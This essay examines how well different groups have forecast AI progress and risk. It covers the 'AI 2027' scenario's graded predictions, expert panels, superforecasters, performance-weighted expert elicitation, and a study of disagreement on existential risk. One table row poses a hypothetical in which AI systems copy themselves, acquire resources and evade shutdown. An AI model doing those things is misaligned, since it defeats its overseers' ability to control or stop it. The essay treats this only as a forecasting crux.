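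The most detailed forecast by outsiders was "AI 2027", a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. It describes AI's progress month by month until AI systems take over AI research in 2027. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, who has a strong record in forecasting competitions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the numerical predictions for 2025 by calculating the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario, so 100% would mean that events were exactly on schedule.

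Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. At 65%, something the scenario placed a year ahead would take about 18 months. The figure depends on the averaging method. Taking each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84% for 2025, but they think this is a worse guide than averaging by category. Todd cites a later estimate of 70 to 90%. The scenario was meant as the single most likely course of events, and its authors' median dates were later, so they would have expected reality to run somewhat behind it.

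The scenario was too slow in one respect, the growth of revenue. Its largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, whereas Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Revenue has exceeded the forecasts of nearly everyone, including the most enthusiastic respondents to AI Digest's survey. Todd may be an exception, since he forecast $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 and thinks this could prove too high.

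The panel of specialists was much further off on FrontierMath than "AI 2027" was on average across its predictions. The specialists expected the score to take five and a half years to rise from 19% to 75%, but it took little more than a year at most, so progress was more than four times as fast as they expected. "AI 2027" erred in the other direction, predicting progress that was too fast, but its average error was only a third. This comparison is between one benchmark and an average of many.

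This evidence doesn't show that the scenario team are the best forecasters of AI. They graded their own work, although they published precise numbers that others can check. Todd, who compared the groups, chose the questions, was a member of the panel, and had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. He openly reports that two of his five formal forecasts were much too low and the other three fell within his ranges. But he doesn't score the groups on a common set of questions.

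All these results also come from the same 18 months, in which AI progressed faster than its earlier trend. Anyone who leaned towards fast progress, for whatever reason, therefore looks accurate, as the optimists among the wind specialists did when costs fell. The researchers, enthusiasts and scenario authors were tested mostly on whether language models would keep improving quickly, which they did, rather than on dozens of independent events. On employment and economic growth, however, most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected little effect by now.

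### Which specialists know about AI?

For a study of biological risks from language models, published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters when a model would match a strong team of virologists at solving practical laboratory problems. Both groups estimated around 2030, but a model had already done it in 2025.

The specialists knew how hard the virologists' problems were. It takes years in a laboratory to learn to tell why a cell culture has died, and much of that knowledge isn't in textbooks, so they may have reasonably concluded that a model trained on text couldn't have learned it. But they needed to know how quickly models had been improving on other difficult tests, which a biologist's work doesn't teach. The top forecasters had no advantage in biology or AI, and their general forecasting skill didn't make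 up for that.

AI enthusiasts made a similar mistake. The median respondent to AI Digest's survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, which it did. The median forecasts were higher, at 60% and 65%, for increases in the hacking and autonomy ratings, which depend more on programming, and those increases also happened. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right, but under OpenAI's definition, a model also counted as "high" risk if it could give meaningful help to somebody with only basic training, and respondents underestimated how soon models could do this.

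The biologists and the AI enthusiasts therefore each relied on the half of the subject they knew, and both underestimated the speed of progress. The same happened in maths, where neither side expected what happened in 2026, although the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute understood the Millennium problems far better than any AI researcher and the AI researchers understood the models better than any mathematician.

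AI forecasters may benefit less from expertise in machine learning, or in the field where people use AI, than from knowing how past benchmarks behaved, how much computing power companies are buying, which tests have a ceiling and what the laboratories have nearly finished. Cotra and the "AI 2027" team specialise in this, unlike most computer science professors. But the few people who have studied AI forecasting for long tend to have started because they expected AI to be important. Their good results since 2024 could reflect either knowledge or enthusiasm, and a year or two of slower progress would help to show which.

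A practical test would be to briefly teach the biologists about trends in benchmark scores, and the AI enthusiasts about laboratory work, before they forecast. If the biologists then moved their dates to 2026 and the enthusiasts hardly changed theirs, the missing knowledge would be the benchmark trends. The briefings would work like the checklist that Tetlock's team proposed for nuclear weapons.

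## Whose AI timelines and risk estimates deserve weight

People who follow the whole field of AI have forecast its recent progress better than most others, but their record covers only about 18 months. Governments most need forecasts for the next few decades, and there well-informed people differ by more than twenty years on when AI will match human experts and by a factor of more than 100 on the chance that it will cause a catastrophe. Anyone without time to judge the arguments has to decide whose forecasts to trust.

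### Current forecasts of human-level AI

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most panel members would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median specialist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

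These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, and they would be later without that assumption. If the chance that AGI arrives this century is 80%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050 is 50% assuming it does, then the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. On the same assumption, the specialists put the chance at 75% by 2065. Without the assumption, their estimate would reach 50% in about 2057.

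The AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", expects much faster progress. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

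The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the same month. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects this to take longer. He discussed the question with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on Patel's podcast, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

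| Forecaster | What they are forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Panel specialists, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters, spring 2026 | Same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company prefers to the best humans | Probably 2027 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
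| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher in-house years before it sold a system that did lawyers' work cheaply, and the panel might take longer still to agree that AGI existed. But if AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028, it's hard to see why the panel would take until 2050 to agree. Full automation may also include physical work, which the panel's definition leaves out, so Erdil may be forecasting a harder milestone than the panel is, and ten years earlier.

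The panel also answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and before METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, reported on its three months inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's findings as the main reason they moved their dates earlier. Some panel members would probably give earlier dates now.

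### How people end up in each group

Few people make a career of AI safety unless they already think AI could be dangerous, so safety researchers would give high estimates of risk even if their work had taught them nothing about it. People who expect AI to change the world are also more likely to join an AI company. Either group could still be right, since some members may have joined because they understood something early. But when a view leads people into a field, its popularity there is weak evidence that it is true.

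Superforecasters are selected by their scores in forecasting tournaments, which can favour caution. Imagine a tournament where half the people give every dramatic event a 5% chance and the other half give 20%. If 5% of the events happen, the cautious half average 0.048 on the 0 to 1 Brier scale, where lower is better, and the others average 0.070, so the organisers pick the cautious half. If the same people then forecast a technology where 20% of dramatic events happen, the cautious half average 0.183 and the rejected half 0.160. Real superforecasters distinguish between events much better than this, but they still qualified mainly on questions where forecasts close to the status quo usually scored well.

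### Generalists and AI researchers

The case for superforecasters is that they have a record of turning mixed evidence into good probabilities, and most have no career in AI to protect. The main objection is that they earned that record on other subjects. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a paper on an AI forecasting system, warns that skill in one domain doesn't necessarily transfer to others, but adds that specialists often forecast poorly in their own fields.

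The evidence from AI supports the objection. Superforecasters were less accurate than specialists in 2022 and did worst in the 2021–2023 benchmark contest, which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the best-calibrated forecasts in that contest came from Steinhardt and from the Metaculus crowd. The crowd's success suggests that people who follow AI can forecast it well without being AI researchers.

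Superforecasters have since changed their views. On the spring 2026 panel, they gave earlier dates than the specialists for both AGI and eight-hour software tasks, so their past scepticism about AI is no longer a good reason to ignore them.

AI researchers understand the systems, so they are the obvious people to ask whether a training method is running out of data or why a model fails at a task. Broad surveys of them are less convincing, because their forecast for when machines will take over all human work shifted by 69 years depending on how the question was worded. People who know AI well also disagree with each other. Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, gives more than a 50% chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029, while Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, gives 10 to 20%.

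They disagree mainly about the "software-only singularity", a scenario in which AI improves AI research so much that progress accelerates for a long time without more computing power or new real-world data. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to consider this likely. Nobody has a track record of predicting such an acceleration, because one has never happened.

It is less clear who the experts are on the dangers of advanced AI. When Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority, Holden Karnofsky argued that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" (quoted in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*). Many more people study the subject now, but it still spans machine learning, computer security, military strategy and politics, and few people know all four well.

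### People with a record on AI questions

A good track record on AI questions seems the best qualification for forecasting AI, since it tests the skill needed. But nearly all these records come from a few years of unexpectedly fast progress, so a good one may reflect optimism rather than understanding.

The AI Futures Project's dates have also moved a lot. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The team's dates hardly changed in August and moved forward again in November. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

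Updating a forecast when evidence arrives is good practice, and the Good Judgment Project's frequent updaters were more accurate for doing it. But the size of the November surprise suggests the earlier ranges were too narrow. The team took METR's estimate to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive.

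The estimate that surprised them, 1.7, is also uncertain. It comes from raising METR's factor of 2 to the power of 0.8, for AI's 80% share. METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 was plausible for the overall speed-up, which would give between 1.2 and 2.4 by the same calculation. The 2027 forecast deserves to be taken seriously, but the date will probably move again, possibly in the other direction.

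### Company insiders

Staff at AI companies see models months before the public does, which matters a lot when capabilities change this quickly. Demis Hassabis's forecast for the Navier–Stokes problem was an example. The main objection is that insiders have reasons to slant what they say, because they have to attract investors and recruits and influence regulators. They also usually can't publish the evidence that would let others check their claims.

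One answer is for outsiders to make forecasts using insiders' data, as METR did at Anthropic. This only partly solves the problem, because much of the data consists of staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work, which Lifland and colleagues warn may be too high.

Outsiders have incentives too. The AI Futures Project campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, and short timelines make a pause look more urgent. An academic who has called AI overhyped for years has a reputation to protect. These motives don't make anyone wrong, but they are a reason to prefer forecasts with numbers and dates, because it is easier to tell later whether the forecaster was wrong.

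### Trend models

Simple trend formulas did well against specialists on energy costs and against individual participants in the 2022 tournament. A model's assumptions are also explicit, so a critic can change one and see how the forecast changes. In AI, though, forecasters have to choose both which trend to extend and what counts as the endpoint.

The AI Futures Project originally extended METR's trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what task length would amount to an automated coder, and people disagree about whether the trend will accelerate. In April, Kokotajlo lowered the task length he required for an automated coder from three years of a person's work to one, because a new model impressed him. He estimated that task length doubles every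 four months, so this judgement alone brought his date for an automated coder forward by about six months.

The team now uses several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", roughly its skill in choosing what to investigate, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff's estimates of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. When the team keeps only the runs of its full model that match METR's estimate, the median is February 2027.

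The agreement between these methods is less reassuring than it looks, because most of them depend on the same company, the same year of rapid progress or the same METR report. An error in one of those would affect several results.

### How much should the 2022 results count?

The 2022 tournament can show how far a few results should shift trust from one group of forecasters to another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave the four AI outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did.

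Someone who trusts both groups equally starts with odds of 1 to 1. A result that the specialists thought three times as likely as the superforecasters did changes the odds to 3 to 1, or a weight of 75% on the specialists and 25% on the superforecasters. Multiplying all four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1, which would leave the superforecasters with almost no weight.

That would be right only if the four results were independent, but they all depended on the same fast progress in language models. If they reflect a single surprise, together they count for only about as much as one result, and the typical ratio (the geometric mean) is 2.8. They probably amount to somewhere between one and four independent results.

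Suppose the specialists give a 40% chance that some AI system will exist by a certain date and the superforecasters give 10%.

| How the four results count | Odds favouring specialists | Weight on specialists | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 to 1 | 50% | 25% |
| As one surprise | 2.8 to 1 | 74% | 32% |
| As two independent surprises | 8 to 1 | 89% | 37% |
| As four independent surprises | 65 to 1 | 98% | 40% |

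The 32% in the second row seems the most reasonable starting point, with some adjustment because the results aren't perfectly dependent. The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. Someone who thought before 2022 that superforecasters were three times as likely to be the better guide would have odds of about 1 to 1 after counting the results as one surprise.

### Weighting people by past performance

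Researchers who collect specialists' estimates have a more formal way of doing this. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known version, the Classical Model. Along with the questions being studied, each expert answers about ten "seed" questions from their own field whose answers the researchers know or will learn (Cooke and Colson 2015, *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*).

For each seed question, experts give percentiles, for example the 5th, 50th and 95th. If there are ten seed questions, a well-calibrated expert's outer two percentiles should contain about nine of the true answers. An expert whose ranges contain only four is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 times. The method scores both calibration and how informative the ranges are, since anyone can be calibrated by giving enormous ranges. It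 multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, then takes a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

In 33 applications between 2006 and 2015, fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate when tested, according to Colson and Cooke in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*. Prominence doesn't seem to be a good substitute for testing. Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang concluded in *On the performance of social network and likelihood-based expert weighting schemes* that weights based on experts' social networks can't replace weights based on their performance.

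Weighting experts by performance usually helps. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) tested ways to get a single best estimate from a panel. Compared with averaging the experts' medians, taking the median of their combined distributions improved accuracy by 29% when the experts were weighted equally and by 58% when they were weighted by performance. Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies.

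That last comparison overstates the advantage of performance weights, because the researchers scored the weights on the same seed questions they had used to set them. Tests on the questions of interest are rare, since the answers usually take too long to arrive. Researchers can instead set the weights on half of the seed questions and test them on the other half. In an earlier check of 13 studies, performance weights did better in 20 of 26 such comparisons, a clear but smaller advantage.

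Weighting experts equally can work as well as weighting them by their performance on seed questions when the experts are similarly good, when there are too few seed questions to tell them apart, or when the seed questions don't resemble the question being forecast. Equal weights did as well for the COVID-19 modellers, but not in the Good Judgment Project.

For AI timelines, the seed questions could be about next year's benchmark scores, company revenues and the length of tasks AI can complete. If they are all about how quickly AI is improving, they will repeat the problem with the 2022 results and give nearly all the weight to optimists. A better set would also include subjects where enthusiasts' forecasts have been too high, such as public concern about AI, so that optimism alone would not earn a high score.

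### Averaging the groups

If no group clearly deserves all the weight, it makes sense to combine the groups' forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, taking medians improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups would have. Combining forecasts also limits the error if one group has badly misjudged the subject.

The objection to averaging forecasts is that it only cancels errors that point in different directions. Nearly every group underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, so their average was too low. Averaging dates for different milestones is worse, because the result isn't a forecast of anything. For example, averaging 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher and 2050 for agreement that AGI exists gives about 2038, which neither group predicted for either milestone.

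The solution is to ask everyone about the same event and average their probabilities for particular years, such as 2030 and 2040, so that the result still reflects their disagreement. If one group gives 60% by 2030 and another gives 5%, the average of about 33% gives a government reason to prepare for both possibilities, whereas an average date would suggest it can wait a decade or more.

### Eight weeks of arguing about risk

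When a person expects powerful AI to arrive doesn't determine how dangerous they think it will be. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger, to find out why. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on a question that divides them.

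The eleven "concerned" participants were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The organisers chose people who disagreed, so the gap between the two groups is wider than the gap between typical specialists and superforecasters.

Participants concerned about AI risk and sceptics estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. Over the project, the median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and concerned participants 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding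 probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to growing attention from policymakers and the public rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed much more about how soon capable AI would become dangerous than about whether it would exist. Their median probabilities that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 were 88% and 90%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the medians were 2045 and 2450. The groups gave similar chances of some severely bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40% and 30%.

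### Which events would change their minds?

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, near-term events that might change people's estimates of the risk. They then forecast the most promising ones, saying how likely each was by 2030 and what they would think of the risk if it happened. These are some of the median answers:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
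|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical way to make AI safe | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
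| AI solves novel maths problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

Each side would be swayed most if its own people changed their minds. Sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold if superforecasters became worried, but would ignore a change of mind among safety researchers. The concerned group would do nearly the reverse. This is probably because participants trusted their own side, but not the other, to change its mind only for good reasons, rather than because they planned to copy their peers.

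Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, one of the five named researchers, now sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. The participants answered a slightly different question, but his estimate gives little sign that researchers like him are becoming less worried.

AI has since solved important open maths problems, so the answer to the maths question will probably be yes. The sceptics were closer, giving this a 20% chance against the other side's 10%, but neither side expected it to change its view of the risk by much. Faster economic growth and mandatory testing of AI systems also made no difference to the median person's view on either side.

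The event in the first row was the best at reducing disagreement, and it would close only about 5% of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two participants under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, whose estimates were 0.2% and 22.9%:

| If evaluators find the dangerous abilities | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| No | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

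Blake put the chance of a yes at 15% and Yael at 31.5%, which the researchers combined into about 22%. A yes would widen the gap between Blake and Yael, since Blake would barely move, while a no would narrow it, because Yael would become less worried. Weighting the two resulting gaps by the combined chance gives an expected gap about one percentage point smaller than the original 22.7.

### Why the two sides started so far apart

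The groups disagreed about what counts as the normal outcome. Sceptics listed the things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group listed the things that would all have to go right for it to survive. If five things must go wrong and each has a 30% chance, the risk is 0.24%. If five things must go right and each has a 90% chance, the risk is 41%. Both calculations are valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the risk estimate depends heavily on which list a person starts with.

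Sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted evidence of real AI systems behaving dangerously. The concerned group thought base rates were a poor guide to something unprecedented, and pointed out that the arrival of humans had often wiped out less intelligent species. Forecasting tournaments mostly reward the sceptics' approach, but seldom include unprecedented events.

The individual estimates were also unstable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes imagining that AI had killed growing numbers of people in two separate incidents, their median risk estimate was 37%, compared with 23% if the incidents didn't happen. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, their median was 17% if the incidents happened and 23% if they didn't. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Perhaps some people thought the deaths would show that AI was out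 of control, while others thought they would prompt governments to act.

### Why a good record is weak evidence about 2100

Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods. Extinction is even harder to forecast, because there is no base rate for a species building something more intelligent than itself, and forecasters can't improve their calibration through repeated attempts. This may be why accuracy on the 2022 tournament's short-range questions was almost unrelated to views about extinction.

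Even reaching 2100 without a catastrophe wouldn't settle which group had the better estimate, because both thought that outcome likely. The sceptics gave it a probability of 99.88% and the concerned group gave it 80%, so it would favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to 1.

Timelines are easier to test than risk estimates. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and Erdil gives 10 to 20%. If it happens, the result will favour Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1, and if it doesn't, it will favour Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1. Many smaller questions should also be settled by then, such as whether AI has learned to do a range of physical tasks. A good record on such questions is a reason to trust someone's next forecast of what AI will be able to do, but a much weaker reason to trust their estimate of the chance that it will kill us.

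For risk, it makes more sense to divide the question and consult different people on each part. Forecasters with a good record on AI can estimate when dangerous abilities will arrive, and safety researchers can judge whether current methods will control them. Generalists may be better at predicting whether governments would respond in time, which is closer to the political questions they have practised on. Multiplying the answers will show which part of the argument the final number depends on, though that number won't be reliable.

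The choice of expert may also matter less for policy than the gap between their estimates suggests. Several sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are far above what anyone should accept.
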